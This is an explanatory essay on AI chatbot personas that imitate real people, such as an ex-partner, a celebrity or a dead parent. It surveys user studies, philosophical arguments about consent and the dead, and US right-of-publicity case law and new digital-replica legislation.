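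In the more recent interviews by Liu and colleagues, some participants did see how clones of themselves talked. The researchers showed 32 people who used Facebook, X or LinkedIn eight ideas for AI clones, such as one that chats with a user's contacts or turns down invitations. For six participants, they also used GPT-4 to build a chatbot that imitated the participant, based on conversation data the participant supplied. Three friends of each of these six talked to the chatbot, and the participant then read the logs.

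People saw the convenience of a clone, but they worried about seeming less authentic and about making everyone online more suspicious. They also tended to adjust their own behaviour to match the clone's, so that others wouldn't notice a difference. If a clone is more cheerful than its owner, for example, the owner may feel pressure to be cheerful in person.

These participants had agreed to the clones, which were meant to work for them. Someone who discovers an unauthorised persona has more reason to be upset but can also disown it, so may feel less pressure to live up to it. *AI Automatons* (2025) suggests that discomfort can grow when a system simulates traits unique to one individual or captures them very accurately. If so, people may be more disturbed by a persona that gets their private jokes right than by a crude one. *Digital Doppelgangers* (Methuku and Myakala, 2025) also warns of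 fragmented identity and unauthorised cloning, but it is a conceptual paper with no data on how people react.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a representative sample of people how they would feel if a former partner made an AI persona of them. Such a survey would be fairly easy to run. It could describe the same persona to everyone but vary whether the maker keeps it private, shares it with friends or uses it for sex, then compare how much people mind each case.

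### Personas that nobody discovers

The known cases came to light through an alert a father had set up, a blog post a friend forwarded, lawyers' searches of a public site, and federal charges against a stalker. None of these would normally uncover a persona that a woman keeps in her own account with a general-purpose assistant. Lee and Joseph counted public Character.AI chatbots, so their count would have missed it too.

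This can make public personas look far more common than they are. Suppose makers create 1,000 private personas and 20 public ones, and people discover one in 200 of the private ones and half of the public ones. The known cases would then be five private personas and ten public ones, so public personas would make up two-thirds of the known cases but only about 2% of the total. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in how easily people discover the two kinds would have a similar effect.

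Malicious personas are probably over-represented among the known cases too. A stalker who wants strangers to contact his victim has to make the persona visible to them, and the harassment gives her a reason to go to the police. Someone who misses an ex has good reason to keep the persona private. The known cases therefore show how much harm a persona can do, but not how often personas cause harm.

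People can also suffer from a persona without learning that it exists. A woman might receive obscene messages and never find out that a chatbot had given out her number. A man's friends might become less friendly to him because of something his persona said, and he might never know why.

A persona with no such effects is harder to judge. Suppose a woman talks to an imitation of her former boyfriend for a month, using a model that runs on her own computer, then deletes it and tells nobody. This does not affect his reputation, safety or peace of mind, although he might have been furious if he had known. More case reports would not settle whether she has harmed him, or wronged him without harming him, because that is a moral question.

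## When imitating someone without consent is wrong

One person can wrong another without harming them. If a man secretly reads his flatmate's diary and puts it back where he found it, the flatmate may never suffer for it but could still reasonably object. The former boyfriend whose persona the woman used for a month and then deleted might have the same kind of objection.

Philosophers disagree about what that objection would rest on, and their explanations give different results for different personas, as three cases show. In the first, the woman builds a persona of her ex from his messages, runs it on her own computer and shows it to nobody. In the second, a fan puts a persona of a living singer on a public site. It is labelled as AI and flirts with anyone who flirts with it. In the third, a daughter uses a commercial app to make a persona of her late father from his texts. He left no instructions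 about this.

### The claim to one's own likeness

The most direct argument against all three personas runs as follows:

1. People are entitled to decide whether others copy their identity, including their voice, manner and way of thinking.
2. A persona copies these things.
3. Therefore, making a persona of someone without their consent wrongs them.

The first premise is too broad. Comedians do impressions of politicians and novelists base characters on their relatives, and few people think they always need permission. De Ruiter (2021) argues for a narrower version, in which protection against the manipulation of hyper-realistic digital versions of our image and voice should count as a fundamental moral right, because both are closely linked to our identity. That right would cover a clone of the singer's voice, but it is less clear whether it would cover a text persona that copies the father's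 spelling and jokes.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm approach the problem from the other end. They don't try to say exactly what people are entitled to. They look for conditions strict enough that almost anyone, whatever their moral theory, should accept a persona that meets them. They call the result the minimally viable permissibility principle. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, divide it into five conditions and apply it to AI versions of Holocaust survivors. Here is how the three personas do:

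| Condition | The ex | The singer | The father |
|---|---|---|---|
| The imitated person gives informed and continuing consent | No | No | No, and he no longer can |
| The persona has some positive value | Yes, if it helps her | Yes, as entertainment | Yes, if it comforts her |
| People who talk to it know what it is | Yes | Only if they believe the label | Yes |
| Someone takes suitable steps to prevent harm | Mostly, since it stays on her computer | Doubtful, since any stranger can use it | Depends on the company |
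| The situation does not call for the real person | Doubtful if she wants a real apology | Yes, for casual fun | Yes, since he cannot be there |

Danaher and Nyholm set strict requirements for consent. The imitated person must know who is copying them and why, have a chance to try the persona before anyone else does, and be able to veto it. They can withdraw at any time, and the maker has to ask again before changing what the persona is for. The second condition is very easy to meet, since amusing yourself is enough. It rules out only pointless or malicious uses, such as tormenting someone. Kozlovski and Makhortykh think this standard is too low for something as sensitive as genocide testimony and would weigh the benefits against the risks.

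All three personas fail the consent condition, but that doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. Meeting all five conditions is enough to make a persona permissible, but Danaher and Nyholm accept that some of the conditions may be unnecessary in some contexts. They also allow that permissibility can be a matter of degree. If so, the persona of the ex is more permissible than the singer's, which also raises problems of honesty and harm.

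Danaher and Nyholm consider the objection that if people are free to throw darts at a picture of their boss at home, it seems they should also be free to make a private persona of the boss to shout at. They reply that a persona is hard to keep private, and that recreating how someone thinks and talks takes much more personal data than painting their portrait. Neither point is decisive against the woman, because her persona never leaves her computer and her ex sent her the messages himself.

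Kozlovski and Makhortykh raise almost exactly her case. They mention Ricky Ma, who built a robot version of the actress Scarlett Johansson, and ask, without answering, whether someone who duplicates an ex-partner "to maintain some form of connection" would need the ex-partner's consent.

### Agreeing in advance, withdrawing, and asking relatives

Imitating someone may be wrong even if they consent to it. A persona can answer questions that the person never answered, so nobody who agrees to one knows what it will say. Kozlovski and Makhortykh doubt that such consent can be properly informed. They also raise the possibility that nobody can validly consent to being duplicated, just as nobody can validly consent to slavery.

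The comparison with slavery seems too strong, because someone who has agreed to a persona, unlike a slave, might be able to change their mind and withdraw. People also authorise others to act for them in situations they can't foresee, for instance by choosing someone to make medical decisions if they fall into a coma. This works because they choose a person they trust and can set limits. The father could similarly have agreed to a persona that only his daughter could use, for two years, and that would never give financial advice.

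Withdrawal is a harder problem in practice. Danaher and Nyholm point out that digital objects are easy to copy and hard to destroy, and they suspect that controlling harm is the hardest of their conditions to meet. If the singer had agreed to a persona and then changed her mind, the site could delete it, but fans who had copied its description could set it up again elsewhere. Her right to withdraw would protect her much better if the site had kept the description hidden from the start.

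Clicking "accept" on a website's terms is no substitute for consent. In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn (2025) notes that people often don't understand what they are agreeing to and can't realistically refuse services they depend on. So a singer doesn't agree to become an AI persona by posting videos on a platform whose terms allow reuse.

Benn also argues that nobody can consent to sexual images on another person's behalf. A relative may approve surgery for an unconscious patient, but may not approve pornography of that patient. If the same is true of sexual personas, neither the singer's manager nor her heirs could authorise one.

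For an ordinary griefbot, relatives have a better claim to a say, but they may want the dead person to speak for them. Kozlovski and Makhortykh imagine a family using a duplicate to promote a political cause the dead person was known to oppose. Relatives already use personas politically. According to Spitale and Germani, Joaquin Oliver's parents made a persona of him partly for their gun-control campaign. Spitale and Germani would give families a more limited role. The person would show before death that they want a persona, and the family or estate would then look after it.

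Relatives can also object on their own behalf. When Qiao Renliang's parents complained about the fans' avatar of their son, they didn't need to prove what he would have wanted, because the video had hurt them. But that kind of objection doesn't help decide the daughter's case if she wants the persona and is her father's only close relative.

Danaher and Nyholm would normally require that the person agreed before dying. Without that consent, they suggest a period when nobody may make a duplicate, and they mention copyright, which often lasts about 70 years after death, as a rough model. A wait that long makes sense for a persona of Jonathan Swift, but the daughter would almost certainly die before she could talk to a persona of her father. They allow exceptions, such as research on a well-known politician, but a rule that protected the father this strictly would prohibit nearly every griefbot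 people make today.

### Private personas and private fantasies

The woman could argue that nobody needs permission to reread an ex's messages or to imagine talking to him. If using the persona is morally no different, she doesn't need permission for that either.

Carl Öhman, who writes on the ethics of digital technology, examined a similar argument about deepfake pornography in 2020. He called it the "pervert's dilemma", and it consists of three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true:

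1. It is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent.
2. It is normally fine to have a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent.
3. If the person can never find out about the deepfake, and nobody can ever share it, there is no morally relevant difference between the two.

The conditions in the third claim remove the obvious objections about distress and reputation. Öhman thinks most people would still feel the maker had done something wrong, though he acknowledges he has no data on this.

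He solves this by judging the whole practice as well as the single act. Men make most deepfake pornography, and most of it shows women. He argues that the practice helps to degrade women as a group, even though no single hidden video does. Sexual fantasies are not a practice of this kind, because all sorts of people have them. So the hidden video is no worse than the fantasy on its own, but it belongs to a practice that is wrong.

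This approach gives little reason to condemn the woman's persona. Press reports describe both women and men making AI exes, and nobody has shown that the practice degrades either group. The father's persona is even further from what Öhman criticizes. The singer's persona is much closer, especially if many of the public personas that flirt on request imitate women who never agreed to them. The label doesn't fix this. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio‑technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) argues that the main harm of such material comes from making and circulating it without consent, and only secondarily from fooling viewers.

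Benn sympathises with arguments about women as a group but says they can't explain why the particular woman in a deepfake has a complaint of her own. She argues that making pornography of someone requires that person's consent, and that an image can be "of" someone either because they are recognisable in it or because it derives from a photograph of them. A photograph of someone's feet is still a photograph of them, even if nobody could tell whose feet they are. Altering the picture doesn't remove either connection, so the maker of a deepfake wrongs the person even if nobody else ever sees it. She and Öhman disagree about this isolated case.

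Benn writes about images, but the two connections she describes, resemblance and derivation, carry over to text fairly easily. A persona that calls the woman by the nickname only her ex used resembles him. It also derives from him if the software retrieves his old messages or trains on them. A persona based only on her description of him from memory resembles him but doesn't derive from him. By Benn's reasoning, the woman needs his consent to use either persona for sexual role-play, even if she keeps it on her own computer.

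Her account is less definite about conversations that aren't sexual. She expects that some other uses of a person's image also require consent, such as advertising and fake political speeches. Simulated romance seems like another plausible example. The ex ended the relationship, but the persona tells the woman every night that he misses her. It uses his own words to give her an intimacy that he has decided to stop giving.

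This helps to answer the comparison with old letters. Lindemann (2022), in *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’*, points out that letters can't answer new questions, whereas a chatbot of the dead produces messages that appear nowhere in what the person left behind. Spitale and Germani give the example of someone who wouldn't mind their family reading their diary after their death, but would mind an AI using it to make new statements in their name, so agreeing to one doesn't imply agreeing to the other. Likewise, by sending the woman his messages, the ex agreed to her reading them, but not to her software writing more.

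The comparison with imagination is harder to answer, because the woman can also invent new words for him in her imagination and make him as loving as she likes. But she knows she made up an imagined apology, while an apology from the persona can feel like new information about him. The persona also uses what he wrote, some of it in confidence, and leaves a record that someone else could find. Both differences shrink if she describes him from memory, treats the result as fiction and deletes it. She is then doing something close to writing a dialogue with him in her diary, and it is hard to see what he could object to beyond her thinking about him.

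The comparison with a fantasy hardly applies to the singer, because only one person experiences a fantasy, while the persona imitating her talks to strangers in her name. She may have to deal with what they come to expect of her. The daughter can compare the persona of her father to the letters mourners write to the dead, but those letters get no reply, so they can't attribute anything new to him as the persona can.

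### What the dead may be owed

Whether the father has a complaint depends partly on whether a dead person can have interests. People often act as if the dead do, keeping promises made to the dying and objecting to lies about those who can no longer answer. If your interest in how others remember you outlasts your death, a persona that damages that interest can wrong you after you die. Sceptics reply that a dead person can't experience anything, so nothing can be good or bad for them any more. Danaher and Nyholm accept, without trying to settle this debate, that the dead retain some interest in how their likeness is used, and that this interest probably weakens with time.

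Öhman had earlier developed a stronger view with the philosopher Luciano Floridi. As Lindemann summarises it, a person's identity consists of their information, so their messages and photos are an "informational corpse". Öhman and Floridi want companies to treat digital remains with dignity, much as museums have to treat human remains, and never purely as a means to profit. They worry that a company will quietly alter the personalities of the dead to keep customers talking. If it made a shy man more outgoing, for example, his family would start to remember him that way.

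*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* develops this worry in the first of three invented but realistic scenarios. Bianca uploads her grandmother Laura's texts and voice messages to an app called MaNana, which offers a free version with advertisements. One evening she calls the griefbot while cooking her grandmother's carbonara, and it suggests ordering carbonara from a delivery service. Laura would never have said that, and Bianca feels she has disrespected her. She wants to say goodbye properly, but the app lets her delete only her own account, not the griefbot.

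Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, who wrote the scenario, want companies to seek consent from people before they die. But they reject a ban on griefbots of people who never gave it, partly because companies would struggle to check whether someone had consented. They want the app to ask the griefbot's maker questions such as whether the dead person ever said how they wanted to be remembered. They also want companies to delete a griefbot respectfully when its maker asks, or after a long period without use. Hollanek told the University of Cambridge that the deletion might involve "a form of digital funeral".

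Asking the daughter such questions would make her think about her father's wishes, which helps if she had never considered them. But it gives him little protection if she doesn't care about them, because she can type whatever answer lets her continue.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh distinguish three things a persona might damage after someone's death: legacy, dignity and agency. Their example is Eva Kor, who survived Josef Mengele's experiments on twins at Auschwitz and later became known for publicly forgiving the Nazis, which other survivors found controversial. She recorded answers for an interactive testimony in 2016 and died in 2019. The testimony can play only what she recorded, but Kozlovski and Makhortykh consider what a generative version might do.

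If it dwelt on her anger and hardly mentioned forgiveness, it would misrepresent her legacy. If a museum had it announce her next appearance, it would offend her dignity by turning her into a puppet. They compare this to a golem, the clay servant of Jewish folklore. If it gave an opinion on the Rwandan genocide, it would override her agency. She forgave the people who had hurt her, but no one can infer from that what she would say to people in Rwanda. They compare this case to a dybbuk, a spirit that takes over a body and speaks through it.

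The father's persona could go wrong in each of these ways on a smaller scale. His daughter might edit out his temper, the app might make the persona recommend a subscription, or the persona might tell her to sell the house, a subject her father never mentioned. The last is the hardest to avoid because the persona is meant to say new things. Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest letting a duplicate say "I" when it quotes the person and adding a disclaimer whenever it goes further. That would make the difference visible, but users might not pay attention to it, since some mourners called a narrator "grandma".

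Because the ex and the singer are alive, they can object to similar distortions without any theory about the dead. They can also correct the record if they find out, as the singer could by telling her fans that she never said something. The ex can't deny a remark he doesn't know a persona has made, but if only the woman reads it, there is nobody else to correct.

### The user's own interests

Lindemann thinks the debate has paid too much attention to the dead and too little to the people who use griefbots. Her argument goes roughly like this:

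1. Respect for people's dignity and autonomy requires protecting them from unnecessary psychological harm and from manipulation.
2. Griefbots are likely to make some mourners dependent and to interfere with grief that would otherwise have gone well.
3. Companies that sell griefbots can exploit that dependence.
4. Therefore, griefbots should not be available without restriction.

The second premise concerns how mourners adjust. Lindemann describes grief as being caught between the world before the death and the world after it, until the two gradually merge. A daughter who messages her father's persona whenever she would once have messaged him can postpone that merging. She also comes to rely on what Lindemann calls a "pseudo-bond", which a company controls. If the company raises its price, she may feel unable to leave. If her father's persona tells her that a T-shirt would look lovely on her,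 she is more likely to look at it than if she saw it in an ordinary advertisement.

Lindemann had no direct evidence for the second premise when she wrote, and the small studies of griefbot users since then can't settle it. The third premise needs much less evidence, since it depends mainly on the incentives of companies whose customers are grieving. It also involves someone doing wrong. Although a daughter wrongs no one by using a griefbot unwisely, a company that uses her father's voice to sell her clothes wrongs her, and perhaps him.

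She proposes that we consider treating griefbots as medical devices for prolonged grief disorder. Companies would have to test them for safety and benefit, and only patients with a diagnosis could use them, under supervision, which would exclude people who are newly bereaved. This would also stop companies from selling griefbots of dead celebrities to everyone, because users would need to have had a real relationship with the person.

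Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska find this too narrow and too restrictive, since it deals only with griefbots meant to help with grief. Bianca, for example, was no longer grieving but missed her grandmother. It would also be hard to enforce, because people can make griefbots with general-purpose assistants, which nobody could reasonably restrict to patients with a grief disorder.

Their other two scenarios support different safeguards. In the second, a dying woman, Anna, trains a griefbot with an app called Paren't so that her eight-year-old son Sam can still talk to her. When Sam uses the past tense about his mother, the griefbot corrects him, and it later begins to describe meeting him in person. Anna and Sam's father both consented, but Sam was too young to understand what the griefbot was. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore want to limit these services to adults and require clear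 warnings about the risks.

In the third, a dying man named Henry secretly makes a griefbot of himself and prepays for twenty years. After the funeral, his son Simon ignores the invitation to use it and gets a stream of messages, some in his father's voice. Henry's daughter Rebecca finds the griefbot comforting at first and then exhausting. Simon and Rebecca ask the company to shut it down, but the company refuses because its contract is with Henry.

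Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska draw a principle of mutual consent from this case. The person whose data goes into the griefbot should agree to it, and anyone meant to talk to it should agree before the service contacts them. Users should also be able to stop using it in a way that gives them some closure. Henry's griefbot had the consent that the daughter's father never gave, but his children still had good reason to object.

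In the cases of the ex and the singer, users have chosen to talk to the persona, so the second half of the principle raises no problem if they are adults. Lindemann's worries about dependence could easily apply to the woman too, but they don't give her ex grounds for complaint. If she is harming herself, a friend might tell her to stop for her own sake, whatever her ex would think.

### Where the accounts agree and part

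None of these writers defends misleading people about what they are talking to, or using an imitation of someone they love to sell them things. Of the three personas, the singer's has the least support. Benn would object to any sexual use without the singer's consent, Öhman's argument counts against the wider practice, and Danaher and Nyholm's principle does not show that it is acceptable. If the persona chatted about music but never flirted, the case against it would be weaker and would depend mostly on how much control people should have over their likeness.

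They disagree most clearly about the father. Danaher and Nyholm would have the daughter wait for decades unless he had agreed or her case qualified as an exception. Lindemann would let her go ahead only with a diagnosis and supervision, and Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would let her go ahead after some thought about what he wanted. They differ partly because they are trying to protect different people. The father's approval would not prevent his daughter from becoming dependent on the persona, and she could use it safely even if he would have hated the idea.

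The disagreement about the ex is more basic: whether people's say over their own identity extends to uses that never affect them. If it does, the woman wrongs him as soon as she has his persona declare a love he no longer feels, even if she deletes it the same night. Otherwise, she has to worry only about leaks and how the persona affects her. Unlike the daughter, she could ask him, although a message from her might bother him more than the persona would. But if she doesn't ask because she is sure he would say no, she can't claim that she didn't know what he wanted.

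## How the right of publicity applies to a living person's persona

The singer has a better chance than the ex or the father of stopping a persona in court. In the United States, her main claim would be under the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. The right varies by state. Quinn Emanuel's *The Right of Publicity in the AI Age* (2023), a law firm's memo, counts about 36 states that recognise it through statutes, court decisions or both. Most of the others have a similar claim for invasion of privacy.

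Suppose a company sells a companion app that imitates a celebrity without asking her. For $10 a month, subscribers text with a persona that has her name and photo, jokes the way she does in interviews, and flirts. To win a right of publicity claim, she would normally have to prove that the company used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that she suffered an injury.

### Identity without a name or a recording

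Her name and photo clearly identify her. But a careful company might give the persona a different name and use a drawing instead of a photo, so it matters how far the law protects someone the company hasn't named or copied directly.

In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a television commercial. When her manager declined, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as she could. The commercial didn't use Midler's name, picture or recordings. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court still held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell something can violate her rights. Tom Waits won a similar case against Frito-Lay in 1992, over a Doritos radio advertisement performed by a singer with the same gravelly voice. The reasoning applies easily to a cloned voice, so a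 company can't defend itself just by pointing out that the singer never recorded the sentences her persona speaks.

In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the court let a right of publicity claim go ahead over an advertisement that used neither the plaintiff's name nor her face. The advertisement showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery like those of Vanna White, the hostess of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. The court reasoned that it was "not important how the defendant has appropriated the plaintiff's identity" as long as it had done so.

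No American court appears to have decided whether a text-only persona can evoke someone's identity in this way. Quinn Emanuel read the older cases as protecting phrases, mannerisms and anything else the public unmistakably associates with one person. On that reading, a nameless persona that mentions the singer's home town, her two dogs and the tour she cancelled probably uses her identity, because fans would recognize her at once. Writing short, breezy messages in lower case probably wouldn't be enough, because thousands of other people write like that.

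Judge Alex Kozinski wanted the court to reconsider White's victory, objecting that it let celebrities sue advertisers for simply reminding the public of them. His objection has some force for chatbots too, because it would be hard to invent a cheerful pop star with a country accent if every such character required a real singer's permission.

### Advantage, consent and injury

The subscription fees make the company's advantage easy to prove. If the persona were free, the singer would have to point to a less direct benefit, such as advertising or new sign-ups. The usual test accepts a non-commercial advantage, but Quinn Emanuel notes that a plaintiff may also have to show a direct connection between the use of her identity and a commercial purpose.

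If nobody asked a singer for permission to imitate her, consent is unlikely to be in dispute. If she agreed to some use of her voice, the dispute will be about what she agreed to. For example, letting a company record her voice for a satnav doesn't mean she agreed to let it use her voice for an AI girlfriend.

A celebrity's injury could be the fee she would have charged. Companies evidently pay such fees, since Kendall Jenner licensed her face to Meta. Courts have also compensated celebrities for distress. When a commercial imitated Tom Waits's voice, the jury awarded him $100,000 for the value of his services, $200,000 for injury to his peace, happiness and feelings, and $75,000 for damage to his professional standing and future publicity. It added $2 million in punitive damages. Waits had said publicly that he didn't do commercials, so the imitation made him look like a hypocrite. A singer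 who has refused to license an AI girlfriend could make a similar complaint about one that uses her name.

### Differences between states

Midler and White both relied on California's common law, which judges developed. Their claims under the state's statute failed. The statute protects a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, but the court held that the agency hadn't used Midler's own voice and that the robot wasn't a likeness of White.

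New York has only a statute, which prohibits using a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" for advertising or trade without written consent. A nameless text persona would therefore be harder to challenge there than in California. A persona with the singer's name on it might be harder to defend because, as the lawyer Schneider (2026) explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, New York doesn't balance the singer's interests against the company's creativity. If a use counts as advertising or trade, the company is liable unless it has written consent. News, commentary, satire and creative works generally fall outside the statute.

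Some other states impose liability for using someone's likeness only if the use is part of an advertisement. That could excuse an app that keeps the singer's name out of its marketing and reveals it only in the chat.

Most courts apply the law of the state where the imitated person lives, according to Schneider, so a company usually can't choose a more convenient law by moving its office. An app with personas of three singers who live in three different states may have to comply with three laws.

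### Whether a persona is a creative work

Biographies, news reports and comedy sketches use real people's identities, often for profit, and the First Amendment protects most of them. A companion company would probably argue that its persona is also a creative work, a kind of interactive fiction.

California's courts use a "transformative use" test to decide such cases. It comes from a 2001 case against an artist who sold lithographs and T-shirts of his charcoal drawings of the Three Stooges. The state's supreme court asked whether he had added significant creative elements or had mainly reproduced the comedians. It found that his drawings were "literal, conventional depictions", so he lost despite his skill. A couple of years later, two musicians sued a comic-book publisher that had turned them into half-human, half-worm villains, and the same court sided with the publisher.

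The singer's persona looks more like the charcoal drawings. Its selling point is its resemblance to her, and every improvement brings it closer to a literal copy. The company could answer that she is famous for singing and has never listened to strangers' problems the way the persona does. A California appeals court rejected a somewhat similar argument in 2011. The band No Doubt had agreed to appear in a video game, but players could unlock the band's avatars and have them perform other artists' songs. The court thought the avatars were still exact depictions of the musicians doing what had made them famous. Chatting is a bigger departure from the singer's work than performing someone else's song, but talking to fans is part of many celebrities' jobs, and some charge for it.

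The fan's story in which blink-182 are adoptive parents has a better defence because, much like a novel, it puts the musicians in an invented plot that nobody would mistake for their lives. But the same persona can play a part in that story for one user and simply imitate the band's singer for another. This makes the defence harder to apply, because courts normally judge a finished work and a persona's output is new for each user.

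NeoCortext's app, Reface, lets users put their own faces onto pictures of celebrities. Kyland Young, a reality-show contestant, found himself in its catalogue and sued. In *Young v. NeoCortext*, a federal judge refused to dismiss his claim in September 2023, according to Quinn Emanuel, partly because the finished picture still showed the rest of Young's body in the setting where he became famous. The ruling didn't decide the whole case, but it suggests that a company can't make a product transformative merely by letting users add something to it.

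A chatbot's replies may not count as speech. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to hold that they do. If other courts agree, chatbot companies may lose the First Amendment defence before a court considers how creative the persona is.

Parody is a narrower defence. A persona that mocks the singer for often cancelling tours is commenting on her, and courts have protected that kind of joke even when someone sells it. In 1996, an appeals court protected trading cards that made fun of baseball players. But a persona that tells subscribers how much it missed them isn't making fun of anyone. Samsung also called its robot a parody, but the court replied that the advertisement's main message was to buy Samsung's video recorders.

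### Who uses the likeness when a fan writes the persona

On Character.AI and similar sites, a fan rather than the company creates the persona. The fan supplies the singer's name, photo and description, and the company's model generates the replies. If the singer sues, the company can argue that the fan used her identity and that the company only supplied the software.

When visual artists sued Stability AI and other makers of image generators, the companies replied that they hadn't used the artists' names. They said users had typed the names into prompts, as they might into Google. The judge dismissed the artists' publicity claims in October 2023 but allowed them to try again.

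*Cross v. Facebook*, a 2017 decision by a California appeals court, would also help the company. Critics of a country rapper had set up Facebook pages about him, and he sued because Facebook earned money from advertisements beside them. The court held that Facebook didn't use his identity when it showed advertisements next to pages that other people had made about him.

A companion site goes further than Facebook, which didn't speak as the rapper. The site's model answers every message in the singer's name, and the site may also recommend the persona to new users and charge them to talk to it faster or for longer. In the Reface case, the judge accepted that a company could be liable for letting users create a product containing Young's image. But NeoCortext had collected the celebrity pictures itself, and a site that waits for fans to upload them can say it hasn't done that.

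The same facts determine whether the company has immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A site loses this protection for anything it helped create or develop, even in part.

The fan's photo and description are plainly information from someone else, but the replies are different. If a subscriber writes that he has had a terrible week and the persona answers that it would cancel a show to be with him, the fan who wrote "flirty pop star, loves her fans" didn't write that answer. The company might argue that its model only carried out the fan's instructions, but the model generated the words, so it is hard to see how the company had no part in creating them. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated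 content would fall outside the immunity. His remark wasn't a ruling, and no appeals court appears to have settled the question for companion chatbots.

Section 230 also doesn't protect websites from intellectual property claims, and courts disagree about whether the right of publicity is one. The federal appeals court that covers California decided in 2007 that the exception applies only to federal intellectual property law, which leaves out state publicity rights. The appeals court that covers Pennsylvania disagreed in 2021 and let the newscaster Karen Hepp sue Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photo. The singer's claim over the fan's photo could therefore fail in Los Angeles and go ahead in Philadelphia, while her claim over the replies might survive in both.

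### Cloned voices and borrowed experts

Two lawsuits in New York come closest to testing how these rules apply to AI that imitates people. Neither has produced a final judgment.

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors who sold recordings to anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr. They say the clients promised to use the recordings only for limited purposes, such as research. The clients turned out to be connected to Lovo, which sells synthetic voices for narration. Lovo offered clones of the actors' voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

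In July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) explains that copyright protected the recordings but not the qualities of a voice. Sage could therefore sue over Lovo's use of her actual recording but not over new sentences in a similar voice. The false advertising claim failed because, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), the judge found that Lovo had truthfully sold the voices as clones of real actors. The singer's false advertising claim would face the same problem, because an app that advertises an "AI version" of the singer is also describing its product truthfully.

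The claims under New York's publicity statute survived, along with those for breach of contract and deceptive business practices. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, called the opinion "a useful map of the issues". Its main lesson for the singer is that state publicity law may protect against voice cloning where federal copyright and trademark law don't.

The actors filed a revised complaint, and a hearing on Lovo's request to dismiss it was set for 16 June 2026. Lovo filed for bankruptcy shortly before the hearing, and the judge paused the case. The company estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The actors may therefore not collect much even if they win.

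The other case concerns people's names rather than their voices or faces. In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly introduced Expert Review, a feature for subscribers paying $12 a month. It commented on their writing under the names of people such as Stephen King and the journalist Julia Angwin. A user might see the words "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and then, beside a paragraph, advice such as "Lead with personal stake". Grammarly hadn't asked Angwin, who found out from another journalist's article. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reported that the feature also named little-known academics and some people who had died.

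Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, on 11 March 2026, on behalf of a group that she says includes at least hundreds of people. Grammarly disabled the feature the same day. In her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), she relies on both California and New York law. She argues that she lost control of her name, received no payment, and might be blamed for bad advice. For example, a student who got a lower grade after following "her" suggestions could blame her.

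Grammarly's use of people's names and published work to generate advice they never gave is the closest American parallel to a text-only persona. A companion site similarly uses a singer's name and interviews to generate messages expressing affection she never felt. The companion imitates more of the person, because Grammarly described its suggestions as "inspired" by the experts and didn't have them chat in the first person. But Grammarly chose the experts itself, so it can't blame a user, as a companion site might blame the fan who created the persona.

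The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits yet. If Angwin wins, companies will find it much harder to argue that a persona is lawful because it has no voice or face. But the court could decide the case only on Grammarly's use of her name to sell subscriptions. Such a ruling would help a singer whose name is on the app but do little for one whom fans recognise only from the conversation.

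Schneider warns that a disclaimer may not help a company whose chatbot answers as a real person, since courts look at the overall commercial impression. He notes that a buried disclaimer "did not save Grammarly from suit", but a disclaimer can't stop anyone from suing, and whether it will help Grammarly win is still undecided.

### New laws on digital replicas

Legislators have responded to AI imitation mainly by protecting voices and faces. This suits forged songs and fake videos, which prompted many of these laws, but it leaves a gap for companions that communicate only by text.

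Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, was the first state law aimed at AI voice clones. It protects a person's voice, whether real or simulated, and makes it unlawful to publish someone's voice or likeness knowing that they haven't authorised it. It also applies to companies with tools whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. An app that speaks in a clone of the singer's voice is an obvious target. A text-only app produces none of these, so the singer would have to rely on Tennessee's protection of her name, which concerns advertising and fundraising.

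The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill in Congress, would create a national right over digital replicas. It defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. That definition excludes a text-only persona, even one with the singer's name, private jokes and full life story. If the app added her photograph to the profile, the bill still might not apply, because it covers newly created imitations, not ordinary photos.

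| Law | Status | What it protects | Does it cover a text-only persona? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's publicity statute | In force; a 2025 amendment made it easier to get court orders | Name, voice, signature, photograph, likeness | Yes, if the company uses the person's name to sell the product |
| New York's publicity statute | In force | Name, portrait, picture, likeness, voice | Yes, if the company uses the person's name for advertising or trade |
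| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since 2024 | Name, photograph, voice, likeness | Mainly if the name appears in advertising |
| Illinois's digital replica amendment | In force since 2025 | Voice, image, likeness | No, though the state's older publicity law also covers names and other identifying attributes |
| NO FAKES Act | Not law | Voice, visual likeness | No |

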